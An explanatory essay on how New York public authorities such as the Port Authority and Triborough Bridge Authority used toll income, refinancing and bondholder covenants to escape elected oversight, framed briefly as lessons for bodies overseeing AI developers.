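# How independent public authorities escaped oversight, and what AI agencies should learn

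## What public authorities are and how governments usually control them

A public authority is a corporation that a government creates for a public task, such as running a port, a toll bridge or a sewer system. It has its own board, and usually its own income and power to borrow. Two in New York became famous for their independence: the Port of New York Authority, which New York and New Jersey founded in 1921, and the Triborough Bridge Authority, which the city official Robert Moses ran for decades. Governors, mayors and legislators found both hard to direct, inspect or close.

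A government that creates a body to oversee AI developers must decide who pays for it, who can dismiss its leaders and who may read its files. The history of public authorities provides about a century of evidence on how such choices work out.

### What sets an authority apart

Lawyers once defined "authority" more narrowly than people use the word today. *The Authority Plan* (Edelstein 1943) reserved the term for agencies that cannot levy taxes and whose debts are "payable solely out of revenues". That would exclude many New York corporations that now count as authorities, because the state repays their bonds out of yearly appropriations (votes by the legislature that allow public money to be spent). An authority in today's broader sense differs from similar public bodies roughly as follows.

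| Body | Who runs it | Where its money comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | An official whom the chief executive appoints and can usually dismiss | Appropriations | Carries out government programmes |
| Independent regulatory commission | Several commissioners with fixed terms | Appropriations, sometimes fees | Makes and applies rules for private firms |
| Private utility | Directors whom shareholders elect | Customers and investors | Sells a service, usually at rates that a state commission approves |
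| Public authority | A board, usually of appointees with fixed terms | Tolls, rents or fees, and bonds | Builds and runs facilities, often setting its own charges |

The most important distinction here is between authorities, whose power comes from what they own and earn, and regulators, whose power comes from the orders they can give. In 1917 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads, ruled on whether New Jersey's side of New York harbour deserved lower freight rates than New York's, but it built nothing and owned no docks. The Port Authority built bridges, but it also spent its first twenty years urging the railroads to merge their wasteful terminals, with almost no success. Edelstein recalls "adamant railroad executives who refused to go beyond the study stage". Lessons from toll bridges therefore apply only partly to regulators.

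No exact national count of authorities exists. The nearest official figure is the Census Bureau's count of special district governments, which are independent local bodies with a narrow purpose, such as fire protection or mosquito control. *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) lists 40,199 of them in 2025, up from 39,555 in 2022. That total includes many bodies that people wouldn't usually call authorities. It also leaves out many authorities, because the Bureau counts a body as part of its parent government when the law ties the two closely together, whatever the body is called (U.S. Census Bureau, *Information Collection*).

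New York has better figures. Joshua Norkin, who directs the state's Authorities Budget Office, told legislators in February 2026 that it oversees more than 600 authorities, more than double the number twenty years earlier (*Testimony of Joshua Norkin*, 2026). The following month, a letter from civic groups put these authorities' debt at $333.1 billion and the office's staff at 17 (Reinvent Albany, *Letter to NYS Govt Budget Leaders on ABO Funding FY 2027*, 2026). Reinvent Albany (2023) reports a wider count of 1,178 authorities in July 2022, which includes inactive and interstate bodies. By then, authorities had issued 97 per cent of the state's own debt.

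### Why governments adopted the form

New York finished the Erie Canal in 1825, and its success set off a wave of state borrowing for more canals and for railroads. *A Short Constitutional History of Entities Commonly Known as Authorities* (Quirk and Wein, 1971) describes how many of these investments failed after the financial panic of 1837. By 1842 the states owed over $200 million. New York had backed railroads with their track as security, but the track was worth little without trains. In 1841 the state sold two lines for $16,100 that had secured $515,000 of debt. Its voters ratified a new constitution in 1846 that barred most state borrowing without a referendum. Other states also adopted limits, some requiring a popular vote and some a large majority in the legislature.

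All these limits applied to "debt", so governments could get around them by borrowing in ways that did not legally count as debt. Courts in many states held that a bond repaid only from a project's own income was not a debt of the state or city, since taxpayers would never owe anything on it. Lawyers call this the special fund doctrine. *Low-Rent Housing and State Financing* (Foley, 1937) shows how far some judges extended it. New Mexico's supreme court let a state commission borrow $175,000 for a new court building, to be repaid from a $2.50 fee on every civil lawsuit, reasoning that the constitution's drafters had only property taxes in mind. Kentucky's highest court rejected this reasoning because a legislature could split its whole revenue into a road fund, a school fund, a health fund and so on, then borrow without limit against each. Foley headed the legal division of the federal Public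 Works Administration and wanted the building to go ahead, but he too called the reasoning in the tax-backed cases "tenuous".

The narrower version of the exception, in which the project pays for itself, won wide acceptance. New York's highest court ruled in 1935 that the Buffalo Sewer Authority's debts did not count towards the city of Buffalo's debt limit. The California State Treasurer's *Special Fund Exception*, part of an official guide to public debt, still applies the exception to bonds that only a public enterprise's revenues will repay, but warns that they may lose this status if general tax money would top up the fund.

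Federal lending then led many governments to use this legal opening. *Recent Developments in Federal-Municipal Relationships* (Foley, 1938) describes a 1932 act that let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, lend to public bodies for "self-liquidating" projects, whose income would repay the loan. The Corporation lent $71 million for the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge, to be repaid from future tolls. From 1933, the Public Works Administration went further by buying local bonds when private investors would not and by giving grants. In *Correspondence between Governor Hill McAlister and President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (McAlister and Roosevelt, 1934), the president also offers Tennessee's governor the Administration's lawyers to help draft state laws on municipal finance.

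By 1938 New York State alone had 33 authorities, including one in charge of a planetarium. Most dated from 1933 to 1935. Governor Herbert Lehman, who had sponsored several, warned in 1936 of "grave danger" that he and the legislature were approving them too readily. The Port Authority's general counsel told Edelstein that avoiding debt limits was the main reason for creating authorities in the 1930s.

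The Port Authority was created mainly because New York and New Jersey shared a harbour. They had quarrelled over it for a century, and neither could govern the other's shore, so they needed a joint body. The founders also wanted to keep party patronage out. The Port Authority could choose its own employees and keep them through changes of government, and it attracted leading engineers such as George Goethals, who built the Panama Canal, and Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge. Edelstein credits this freedom for much of the authority's success, though he writes as an insider and calls the authority "we".

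### How a revenue bond works

Suppose a county needs a bridge that costs $10 million. The county would ordinarily issue general obligation bonds, which it pledges its taxes to repay and which its voters may have to approve. Instead, the state creates a bridge authority. The authority sells $10 million of revenue bonds, which are loans from investors that only the bridge's income will repay. At 5 per cent interest over 30 years, the authority must pay investors about $650,000 each year.

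Drivers cross 600,000 times a year at $2 a time, which brings in $1.2 million. Staff and upkeep cost $225,000, leaving a net income of $975,000. Coverage is net income divided by the yearly debt payment, in this case 1.5. Investors watch it closely to judge how much traffic the bridge can lose before they go unpaid. If crossings fell by a quarter, coverage would drop to about 1.04. If they fell by 30 per cent, the authority would be about $35,000 short.

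Investors therefore want legally binding promises, called bond covenants, before they lend. The authority might promise to raise its tolls whenever coverage drops below 1.2. Bondholders can enforce that promise, so a governor who wants a lower toll cannot simply order one. In a normal year, the authority has about $325,000 left over that no legislature voted to give it. After 30 years it has paid off the debt, and the county could in principle take over the bridge and stop charging tolls.

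Americans had little experience with such bonds when the Port Authority began. Spokane, in Washington State, tried one in about 1895 and was soon in court over it. The Port Authority's first issues, of $14 million and $20 million in 1926, were much larger than any earlier public offering of the kind, and they financed toll bridges that did not yet exist.

### The case for authorities and the case against

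The arguments for public authorities are practical. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public Authorities* (2017) explains that borrowing through an authority lets officials start building sooner and spread the cost over the years people use the project. Another argument is that the people who benefit from a project pay for it. Drivers who chose the Port Authority's crossings paid for its debt of about $200 million, and Edelstein notes that anyone with time to spare could still take a ferry, at a much lower fare than before the authority entered the field.

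In *The Rise of the Public Authority*, the historian Gail Radford (2013) is more critical of public authorities. She traces them to late nineteenth-century officials who had been blocked by legal and financial barriers, and her examples range from a Massachusetts agency that runs 13 parking lots and garages to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power producer. Hunt (2015), in *Gail Radford. The Rise of the Public Authority*, quotes her main charges. Authorities "generally lack democratic accountability", they tend to "fragment and commercialize the public sector", and they serve social justice and regional planning badly. The bridge example shows why the last two charges are credible even when the managers are honest and able. An authority funded by tolls has a strong reason to build what drivers will pay for, and little reason to build a bus line that loses money or to coordinate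 its plans with anyone else's.

Donald Axelrod, a former New York State budget officer, was more concerned with secrecy and waste. His 1992 book *Shadow Government* estimated that the country had about 35,000 authorities and similar bodies. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book, it charges that their activities are largely beyond electoral control and that many are mismanaged and corrupt. Axelrod accepted that authorities meet real needs, and he blamed outdated constitutional limits for driving governments to use them. According to Reason's *Brief Review* (1993), he wanted states to do the work directly and openly or, failing that, to impose stricter disclosure and closer oversight. The libertarian magazine's reviewer preferred selling the facilities to private owners, arguing that the market would then provide the oversight, but this argument is weak for a bridge with no competitor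 nearby.

Howard Frant's article *Reconsidering the Determinants of Public Authority Use* (1997) casts doubt on a premise common in this debate, that authorities are "borrowing machines" which states create to get better access to lenders. Frant examined why some states use authorities more than others. The factors associated with heavy use seem to differ from those associated with general obligation borrowing, which suggests that purely fiscal motives are not the main cause.

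This seems to conflict with the Port Authority counsel's recollection of the 1930s, but both can be right. Frant asks why states differ, and debt limits can explain why authorities were first created without explaining which states later used them most. New York, the source of many of the critics' examples, also uses authorities unusually heavily. If Frant is right, Axelrod's hope of shrinking the shadow government by lifting debt limits looks optimistic, because officials would still want bodies that can hire, build and charge on their own terms.

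### The five ordinary controls

Elected governments usually control a public body in five ways, the most regular of which is the **vote on money**. A department must return to the legislature for each budget, and legislators can then ask questions, attach conditions or cut funding. An authority funded by tolls can operate without this vote. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2017 that New York's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, wanted to close that gap by requiring the legislature to approve all spending by authorities.

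**Appointment and removal** powers give elected officials a say in who runs an authority. Fixed terms weaken this control because a new governor inherits the previous governor's board. Removal protection, a rule that appointees can be dismissed only for stated causes, weakens it further.

**Access to records and audit** makes the other controls usable by letting legislators see what needs correcting. By law the Port Authority sent its minutes to both governors and reported every year to both legislatures. In 1940 a New Jersey legislative commission held lengthy public hearings on whether lower tolls would raise the authority's net income, and concluded that its toll policy was sound.

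**Limits on purpose and lifespan** are written into the founding law. A legislature can confine an authority to one bridge and require it to dissolve once it has repaid the bonds, or add a sunset clause, which ends the authority on a set date unless legislators renew it. Edelstein granted that such limits were sometimes proper, but he opposed them for the Port Authority, arguing that a solvent authority that only collected and paid out revenue would fail to justify its existence. His argument is appealing, but following it would keep a successful authority going indefinitely.

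The legislature's **power to amend the founding law** backs up all of these controls. A legislature that created an authority can change its board, duties or income, or abolish it. But an amendment needs a majority willing to act, and the Port Authority's needs one in each of two states. The Contract Clause of the US Constitution also bars states from passing laws that impair contracts, so a promise to bondholders may prevent a later legislature from changing part of the founding law.

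Politicians can oversee a public authority without approving every decision it makes. An authority is independent in single decisions if nobody outside it can dictate which engineer it hires or which bid it accepts. It is free from all review only if nobody can examine those decisions afterwards, replace the people who made them or change the rules for the next ones. Judges decide cases independently but are still subject to review, since higher courts hear appeals and legislatures rewrite statutes.

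The early Port Authority was in a similar position, at least as Edelstein tells it. It once decided to take a side on the St Lawrence Seaway, a disputed plan to open the Great Lakes to ocean shipping. Its stance seemed to contradict state policy, so both governors called the commissioners in, and the commissioners gave way. With the governors' consent, the authority's expert still advised the congressional committee studying the plan.

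The five controls differ in how easily officials can abuse them. Audits and amendments are hard to use to steer a single decision, because an audit comes after the event and an amendment usually changes the rules for all later decisions. Budgets and dismissals are more dangerous, because a governor who can fire the board over one contract can in effect award that contract. This is a good reason to protect board members from removal and give the authority a secure income, as long as its books stay open to inspection and the legislature can still change the law.

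## How toll income and refinancing kept an authority alive

In 1916 New York City's engineers planned a bridge between Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens. The city began building it as a toll bridge in 1929 and spent more than $5 million, then stopped work in May 1932 because the city's finances were failing. A state law that took effect on 7 April 1933 created the Triborough Bridge Authority to finish the job. The authority was supposed to complete one crossing, repay its lenders from the tolls and hand everything over to the city. It still exists and now runs seven bridges and two tunnels.

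### The plan to close in 1957

On paper, the city had firm control over the new Triborough authority. Judge Opper (1944) listed the city's controls in *White v. Commissioner*, a US Tax Court case on whether interest on the authority's bonds was taxable. The mayor appointed the three board members and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The city's comptroller, its chief financial officer, held the authority's money, audited payments before making them and could examine the authority's books. The city also owned the land, and it would receive the authority's remaining property and rights once the authority had paid all its debts.

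Voters never approved the authority's bonds, and the comptroller left them out of the city's debt statements. When the tax case reached a federal appeals court, Judge Hand (1944) called the authority "in essence a Department of the city" in *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. White's Estate*. Judge Frank dissented, pointing out that the city had carefully avoided issuing the bonds itself because they would then have counted towards its debt limit.

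Federal money paid for most of the bridge. The Public Works Administration gave $9.2 million and lent $35 million by buying the authority's bonds. Moses, by then the authority's chief executive, prepared a chart of the finances for the opening on 11 July 1936, and the Brooklyn Times Union published the figures in *President Joins in Ceremonies Opening $60,000,000 Triborough Bridge* (1936). The authority was to repay the loan over 20 years, starting with $500,000 in 1938 and ending with $2.9 million in September 1957, and to pay 4 per cent interest on the outstanding balance. If it had kept to this plan and borrowed nothing more, it would have closed in 1957.

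### The refinancing of 1937

The plan lasted about six months. In late January 1937, Governor Lehman signed a bill that gave the authority a second crossing, the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, according to the New York Herald Tribune's *Lehman Signs Bill Unifying Bridge Projects* (1937). The bill provided for $53 million of financing, including $35 million to repay the federal loan, which the Reconstruction Finance Corporation then held. The board voted to issue the new bonds on 23 April.

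Living New Deal's *Bronx-Whitestone Bridge* quotes a 1970 book in which Moses described the deal. The federal lender received $7 million in cash and about $28.5 million in new bonds, so most of the repayment replaced one debt with another. Refunding, or issuing new bonds to replace old ones, usually saves interest, but here both the old and new bonds paid 4 per cent. The authority instead gained $18 million of extra borrowing and a second source of tolls. The Whitestone bridge opened in April 1939 and cost less than $20 million.

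Two clauses in today's law show how such a deal postpones an authority's end. One is the closing clause in section 552 of the state's Public Authorities Law, in the New York State Senate's *Triborough bridge and tunnel authority*, under which the authority exists "only for a period of five years and thereafter until" it has paid its bonds and other liabilities. Five years is therefore the minimum, and the authority can continue indefinitely while it remains in debt.

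Section 561, *Bonds of the authority* (New York State Senate, 2014), lets the authority replace its bonds "whenever it deems refunding advantageous or desirable", even if they have years left to run. A single issue may pay off old bonds and raise money for "any other corporate purpose or power". New bonds can last up to 50 years, and the board authorises them by its own resolution, which needed two votes on the original three-member board.

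Suppose that in 1956 the authority owes only $2.9 million of its debt from the 1930s. It sells $20 million of 40-year bonds, pays off the old debt and spends the other $17.1 million on a tunnel. The authority will now stay open until 1996 unless it pays off the new bonds early.

Section 552 also lets the authority charge tolls on any crossing for the benefit of any of its bondholders, including those whose money built something else. Drivers therefore keep paying tolls on a bridge that has earned back its cost for as long as the authority has any debt. Even if the authority borrowed less, it might not close any sooner, because the clause on when it closes now also counts debts of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) that toll revenue helps to repay. The MTA, which absorbed Triborough in 1968, can also replace Triborough's bonds with its own under another section published by the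 New York State Senate.

Some of the present wording was added after 1937, since it refers to agencies that did not exist then. But the newspaper report, the court records and Moses's account agree that the 1937 law combined refinancing with a second bridge. This pushed back the closing date. By March 1945, the Triborough Bridge Authority (1945) described 1980 as the existing time limit on its debt, 23 years later than Moses had originally planned.

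### How much debt the tolls could support

Investors limit this kind of postponement, because they will buy new bonds only if they expect the tolls to repay them. The following formula gives the most that an authority can borrow:

B = (R/c) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

B is the total debt, R the yearly net income, c the coverage lenders require, r the interest rate and n the number of years. Dividing R by c gives the largest yearly payment the authority can promise. The rest of the formula converts those yearly payments into their value today. A dollar due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t now, because that smaller sum would grow to a dollar by then. Adding up these values for all n years gives the fraction on the right.

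A hypothetical authority has a net income of $10 million a year. At coverage of 1.5, meaning that net income is 1.5 times debt payments, it can promise bondholders $6.67 million a year. Over 40 years at 4 per cent interest, each dollar of yearly payment supports $19.79 of debt, so the authority can borrow about $132 million. The table shows what happens when the terms change but the income stays the same.

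| Coverage | Interest rate | Years | Debt that $10 million a year supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | 20 | $91 million |
| 1.5 | 4% | 40 | $132 million |
| 1.4 | 4% | 40 | $141 million |
| 1.5 | 3% | 40 | $154 million |
| 1.4 | 3% | 40 | $165 million |

If investors come to trust the authority, they may accept coverage of 1.4 and interest of 3 per cent. The authority can then borrow $33 million more with no increase in traffic. Most of that gain comes from the lower interest rate. Extending the repayment period from 20 to 40 years adds about $41 million.

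Triborough's figures show how a longer repayment period let it borrow much more for nearly the same yearly payment. At 4 per cent interest, level payments of about $2.6 million a year would repay $35 million in 20 years, and about $2.7 million a year would repay $53 million in 40 years. Triborough's actual payments were less even, but the comparison explains why a young authority with one good bridge could take on so much more debt.

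Investors accept a lower interest rate when they owe no federal income tax on the interest, but for years it was unclear whether interest on authority bonds was taxable. Frank noted in his dissent that bankers selling $50 million of Triborough bonds in February 1940 had warned buyers about this uncertainty. Hand's ruling settled the question in the authority's favour. The following March, the authority sold $110 million of bonds at 2 and 2.25 per cent to replace debt at 2.75 to 3.25 per cent. It credited the ruling for the low rates.

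### How new crossings supported new debt

Building a toll crossing uses up borrowing capacity, but the income from the crossing allows the authority to borrow more. Suppose an authority has a net income of $10 million a year, which supports $132 million of debt, and it already owes $100 million. It borrows the remaining $32 million to build a tunnel that brings in $3 million a year after running costs. Its net income is now $13 million, which supports about $172 million of debt on the same terms. Since it owes $132 million, it can borrow about $40 million more and build again.

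The loop works only if the new crossing earns enough to replace the borrowing capacity it uses. With required coverage of 1.5 and 4 per cent interest over 40 years, it must earn about 7.6 per cent of its cost each year. If the $32 million tunnel earned only $1.6 million a year, or 5 per cent, the authority could borrow another $21 million instead of $40 million. It could continue for a while, but each weak project would use up some of the surplus from the strong ones. On easier credit terms, with coverage of 1.4 and 3 per cent interest, a project needs to earn only about 6.1 per cent.

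These figures assume that the authority can spread all its debt over a new 40-year term by refunding its old bonds. Otherwise, those bonds would keep their original due dates, and large payments on them would leave less income to promise to new lenders.

Mergers gave Triborough more toll income. It absorbed the New York City Parkway Authority in 1940, gaining the Henry Hudson, Marine Parkway and Cross Bay bridges, and then the New York City Tunnel Authority in 1946. To protect existing bondholders, legislators provided in section 552-a that neither the bridge nor the tunnel authority's tolls could pay for bonds the other had issued before the merger (New York State Senate, *Consolidation*, 2014). This restriction did not apply to bonds the combined authority issued later, including refunding bonds, so it could replace the old debt with bonds backed by both bridge and tunnel income.

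Taxpayer-funded roads also brought traffic to the authority's bridges. In its 1945 announcement, the authority told investors that city, state and federal road building would bring it more traffic, and it listed more than a dozen roads, including the Van Wyck, Cross Bronx and Brooklyn-Queens expressways. Other governments would pay for most of this programme, while the authority would collect tolls from many of the drivers. *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, by the historians Ballon and Jackson, also stresses how much Moses's building depended on federal funds. No legislature voted on the authority's budget, but its income depended heavily on spending by other governments.

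Refinancing also had ordinary, useful purposes. The 1945 refunding lowered the interest rate without changing the final due date of 1980. The authority planned an estimated $2.75 million of postwar construction work, including new pavements and paint, and promised to use the interest savings to pay off the whole issue "at the earliest possible date". But it later opened the Throgs Neck Bridge in 1961 and the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in 1964, and it never became debt-free.

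### How bridge money reached roads and parks

Even the original bridge project included 14 miles of highway approaches and opened up parks on the two islands the bridge crossed. Before the 1937 refinancing, engineers saved money by leaving eight traffic lanes out of the design, and the authority spent part of the saving on the East River Drive, a road along the Manhattan shore.

The law now lets the authority undertake a long list of projects. Section 553, in Counsel Stack's *Powers of the authority*, starts with the Triborough Bridge and goes on to other bridges and tunnels, parking garages, a convention centre and new subway cars. A garage near Columbus Circle may include space for exhibitions, sporting events and shops. The most recent addition is the programme that charges drivers to enter central Manhattan. The authority could not take on new crossings or other major projects until legislators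 added them to the list.

Roads and parks needed much less specific permission. With the city's consent, the authority may build parks, parkways and highways that connect "directly or indirectly" with one of its projects. It may also build unconnected ones "for the purpose of attracting or facilitating traffic". The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) broadens this power further by defining "highway" to include any road, street, avenue or boulevard, along with its parking fields. Almost any large road in New York could plausibly bring some traffic to a bridge. Section 553-a, the New York State Senate's *Additional powers in relation to Brooklyn Richmond project* (2014), uses nearly the same wording for the Narrows bridge.

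This wording suited an authority that depended on tolls. A free road earns nothing itself, but it raises the income that supports the authority's debt when it leads drivers to a toll bridge. A park only costs money unless it attracts drivers who pay tolls. The authority could afford some parks because its crossings earned more than their bonds required, and the parks won it public goodwill.

Robert Caro, who wrote the 1974 Moses biography *The Power Broker*, went further, arguing that such wording let Moses "build any type of public facility he chose anywhere" (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Power and Democracy in Urban Planning*). The statute does not go that far. The city had to consent to the roads and parks, and the authority lost all control over them once it had built them. For the Whitestone bridge and its surroundings, the New York State Senate's *Selection of site* requires approval from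 both the mayor and the board of estimate, which then controlled the city's spending and land.

The city could veto a project by withholding its consent, but that meant refusing a road or park that someone else would build. The long-term costs to the city were easier to overlook. It had to pay for land used solely for new parks beside the Whitestone bridge and maintain the connecting roads, even though the authority had designed these projects partly to increase its own toll income.

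New York wrote tighter rules for some other authorities. The State Bridge Authority, for example, may build highway connections only if a state commissioner from outside the authority approves them and supervises the construction, according to an extract from its law published by the New York State Senate.

### Which powers the escape required

Toll income was only part of the reason for Triborough's independence. An authority may also be able to keep its surpluses, borrow against future income and choose new projects, and each of these powers has a different effect.

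| Power | What it achieves alone | Triborough's position |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Pays running costs and debts without an appropriation | Set and collected its own tolls, within its agreements with bondholders |
| Keeping surpluses | Pays for extra works while the authority lasts | Could save or spend them, within the same agreements |
| Borrowing against income | Postpones closure and raises large sums at once | Could refund at any time by vote of its own board |
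| Choosing new projects | Gives the authority more to do, if it has the money | Needed the legislature for new crossings and the city for roads and parks |

If an authority put all its net income towards its debt, the more it earned, the sooner it would close. The hypothetical authority with net income of $10 million a year would repay its $132 million debt in a little over 19 years instead of 40. Section 561 allows Triborough to buy back its bonds with spare funds, but does not require it to.

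The authority could have kept its surplus and spent it on roads or parks, but it would still have closed when its last bond fell due. Only borrowing could postpone that date, so the authority needed the power to issue new bonds before the old ones were paid off, and a clause that let it stay open as long as it had debt. To grow into a citywide builder, it needed all four powers.

Caro put more weight on new projects. He argued that an authority had to keep building, because otherwise the tolls would pay off its bonds and it would have to close. Moses, he reported, dreaded having to "sit around and collect nickels and dimes for the rest of my life". Legally, Caro's argument is slightly too strong, since the board could have replaced its old bonds with longer ones and built nothing. But new projects probably made the continued borrowing acceptable, because refunding alone would have been hard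 to defend in public, while a new bridge gave investors more income and politicians something to open.

A regulator that keeps its licence fees can avoid the yearly vote on its funding, but if it cannot borrow, it cannot use debt to postpone its closure.

Refunding clauses like Triborough's are standard in New York. The Nassau County Bridge Authority's clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 661*, is almost identical and also lets one bond issue combine refunding with other purposes. The authority's closing clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 653*, is similar too, and keeps the authority in existence until March 1985 "and thereafter" until it has paid its debts. Both clauses have ordinary purposes, since an authority needs to be able to refinance when interest rates fall and bondholders need a legal body that will exist until they are repaid.

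The ceiling on debt is the more telling difference. In Nassau, the county legislature fixes the total that the authority may borrow. The State Bridge Authority has a limit of $153.255 million, besides its power to refund bonds, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Smaller authorities have limits of $10.05 million in Counsel Stack's *Bonds of the authority* and $3 million in the New York State Senate's *Bonds of the authority*. Nassau's limit excludes old bonds that the authority is replacing, so it can refinance freely to save interest but must stay under the ceiling when it borrows more for something new.

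Section 561 gives no figure for a limit on Triborough's bonds, but it explains how to count bonds towards a limit, so one elsewhere in the law could still apply. It restricts the growth of debt through refunding in only one narrow case. When the authority promises to replace short-term debt with new bonds, it may not commit to issuing more than 110 per cent of the amount it is replacing.

An authority with a debt ceiling needs its legislature's permission to borrow beyond it, but the legislature may agree. Triborough started with a limit of $35 million and needed a new law in 1937 to raise $53 million. Legislators could have held it to one bridge and its 1957 closing date, but they approved a second bridge instead.

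## How promises to bondholders restricted later legislatures

Bonds also made it harder for later legislators to change an authority's founding law. Earlier legislatures often promised investors that certain parts of the law would stay the same until the authority had repaid its debt, and those promises became contracts once investors lent money relying on them. The Contract Clause then protected the promises, which could prevent a newly elected majority from carrying out its policy.

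### How a statute becomes a contract

Most laws give nobody a lasting right. A legislature that lowers a tax this year can raise it again next year, and the Contract Clause does not apply. A statute becomes a contract only if its wording and circumstances show that legislators meant to give private parties enforceable rights against the state.

In Section 563 of New York's Public Authorities Law, *Agreement of the state* (New York State Senate), the state "does covenant and agree" with Triborough's bondholders that there will be no competing road crossings in certain places until the authority has paid them in full. The state also promises not to limit the authority's right to charge the tolls it needs to cover its running costs and meet its agreements with bondholders.

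The legislature writes such a promise into a statute, and the authority repeats it in its contracts with investors. The New York State Senate's *Agreement of the state* (2014), a law on the Metropolitan Transportation Authority's debts, expressly allows the agencies to include the state's pledge in those contracts. Investors then buy the bonds at a price that partly reflects the promise. If a later legislature repeals it, any of those investors can ask a court to strike down the repeal, so an ordinary majority vote, which created the promise, is no longer enough to break it.

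Section 563 protects Triborough's northern bridges from competing vehicle crossings of the East River north of 73rd Street, and its tunnels from competing ones south of the Queensboro Bridge, at 59th Street. A new road bridge in the 14 blocks between would not break either promise. The northern promise exempts Triborough's own projects, so the authority could add the Throgs Neck Bridge, but the city could not build a free bridge beside it. For the tunnels and the Narrows bridge, the law also allows new crossings that carry only trains, subject to the rights of people who held bonds in 1955.

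Suppose Triborough sells 40-year bonds in 1950, and by 1960 the city wants a free road bridge at 90th Street. Before permitting it, the state must wait until 1990, pay the bonds off early if their terms allow, persuade the bondholders to give up the promise, or compensate them. The promise also covers bonds that the authority sells later, so each time it issues new bonds to repay old ones, it could extend both the promise and its own life.

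An authority's board can make binding promises too. In 1958 a New Jersey bill proposed that the Port Authority take over commuter rail lines between the two states. The authority opposed the bill and added a term to its contracts with bondholders. Under this term, the authority could not issue bonds backed by its main reserve fund for a new kind of facility unless it first certified that doing so would not materially harm its credit. The bill failed, but the term remained. An appointed board had made it harder for two elected legislatures to give the authority a new task, and neither legislature had voted on the term.

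### How strictly courts had read the clause

The framers of the Constitution wrote the Contract Clause to stop states from helping debtors escape private debts, for example by letting them repay in nearly worthless paper money. *Revival of the Contract Clause* (1978), a comment in the Ohio State Law Journal, traces how courts later extended the clause well beyond private debts. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall applied it to a state's own grant of land, and for much of the nineteenth century judges treated it as an almost absolute ban on state laws that impaired contracts.

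The Supreme Court loosened the rule during the Depression. Minnesota had given homeowners extra time to recover foreclosed property if they paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Court upheld the law in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), holding that a state could alter contracts by reasonable measures that served a legitimate public purpose.

In 1942 the Court even allowed changes to municipal bonds. Asbury Park, New Jersey, could not pay its debts, and a state law let it exchange its old bonds for new ones with lower interest and later due dates if creditors holding 85 per cent of the debt agreed. The exchange raised the bonds' value because the city could now realistically repay them. By the 1970s, a state that wanted to change a promise to its lenders had good reason to expect the courts to allow it.

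### The bargain over the Hudson tubes

The privately owned Hudson & Manhattan Railroad ran commuter trains between Manhattan, Hoboken and Newark through the Hudson tubes, a set of tunnels under the Hudson River. It had been in bankruptcy proceedings for years. A reorganisation plan approved in 1959 left it with enough cash to run for two more years but none for new equipment. In 1960 officials proposed that the Port Authority take it over.

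The Port Authority had stayed out of passenger rail for decades. In 1927, New Jersey's legislature told it to plan passenger services. New York's legislature agreed the following year, but Governor Alfred E. Smith vetoed the bill because he wanted the authority to concentrate on freight. The authority's managers now feared that the tubes would be only the first of many loss-making railways. The commissioners told a New Jersey Senate committee that they could not borrow the money unless the states promised investors a limit on future rail losses.

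Investors' fears were probably real, but the authority had helped stir them up. In 1959 an adviser to New York's governor suggested that the authority finance new commuter trains, which the railroads would pay for through rent. Austin Tobin, the authority's executive director, pressed investment bankers to object in writing. One banker who thought the idea worth studying refused, and recorded that Tobin had been "rude, officious and impertinent". Tobin later acknowledged appealing to the bankers and said he would do so again.

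The two states made their promise in 1962, in the legislation that let the authority buy the tubes and build the World Trade Center. They agreed with each other and with bondholders not to spend the authority's pledged income or reserves on railways, apart from a few permitted uses. These included the existing tubes, freight facilities and tracks on the authority's road bridges. The authority could add another passenger line if it expected the line to pay for itself, counting any state subsidies. It could also add a loss-making line if its total passenger rail losses, including debt payments, stayed within a tenth of its general reserve fund. Holders of 60 per cent of the bonds could waive the limits.

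This covenant allowed for some additional trains, and would allow for more as the reserve fund grew. But losses on the tubes, which the authority renamed PATH, grew faster than the fund.

| | 1962 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| General reserve fund | $69 million | $173 million |
| Yearly rail loss the covenant allowed | $6.9 million | About $17 million |
| PATH's yearly loss | $6.6 million (long-term forecast) | $24.9 million |

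A main reason was that the fare stayed at 30 cents despite recommendations to raise it. By 1973 the authority could not issue bonds for any new passenger line that would lose money.

### The repeal

In 1972 the two governors agreed on a $650 million plan for a rail link to Kennedy Airport and a PATH extension through Newark Airport to Plainfield, New Jersey. The authority would pay a little under $300 million. To help it do so, the states cancelled the covenant in May 1973, but only for bonds the authority had not yet sold. This was plainly legal, since nobody had bought those bonds relying on the promise.

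Repealing the covenant only for new bonds was also of little immediate use, because existing bondholders kept their rights. The bank that later sued told the Supreme Court that the covenant would in practice last until 2007. Meanwhile, the Plainfield extension became more expensive, New Jersey would not contribute more, and the expected federal grant did not come. New Jersey then elected a governor who favoured full repeal, and the oil crisis strengthened the case for public transport. In 1974 both states repealed the covenant for existing bonds as well. New York's governor, Malcolm Wilson, wanted the courts to settle the matter, and signed "with great reluctance" a bill that he said overturned "a solemn pledge of the State".

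The United States Trust Company of New York, a bank, sued New Jersey. The bank held about $96 million of the authority's bonds for itself and its clients, including about $72 million issued while the covenant applied to new bonds. New Jersey's courts upheld the repeal. The bank appealed to the US Supreme Court, where two of the nine justices took no part in the case.

### Blackmun's test and Brennan's dissent

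In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the repeal by four votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion found that the covenant was a contract because it used the language of agreement and had helped the states sell bonds for the tubes and the World Trade Center. The repeal impaired that contract by removing an important protection without replacing it.

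A state may still impair a contract sometimes, but Blackmun held that the impairment must be "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose". Courts usually defer to legislators on whether an economic law meets this test, but he deferred less here because the state was changing the terms of its own debts. "A governmental entity can always find a use for extra money," he wrote. If any good cause could justify an impairment, the clause would not protect lenders at all.

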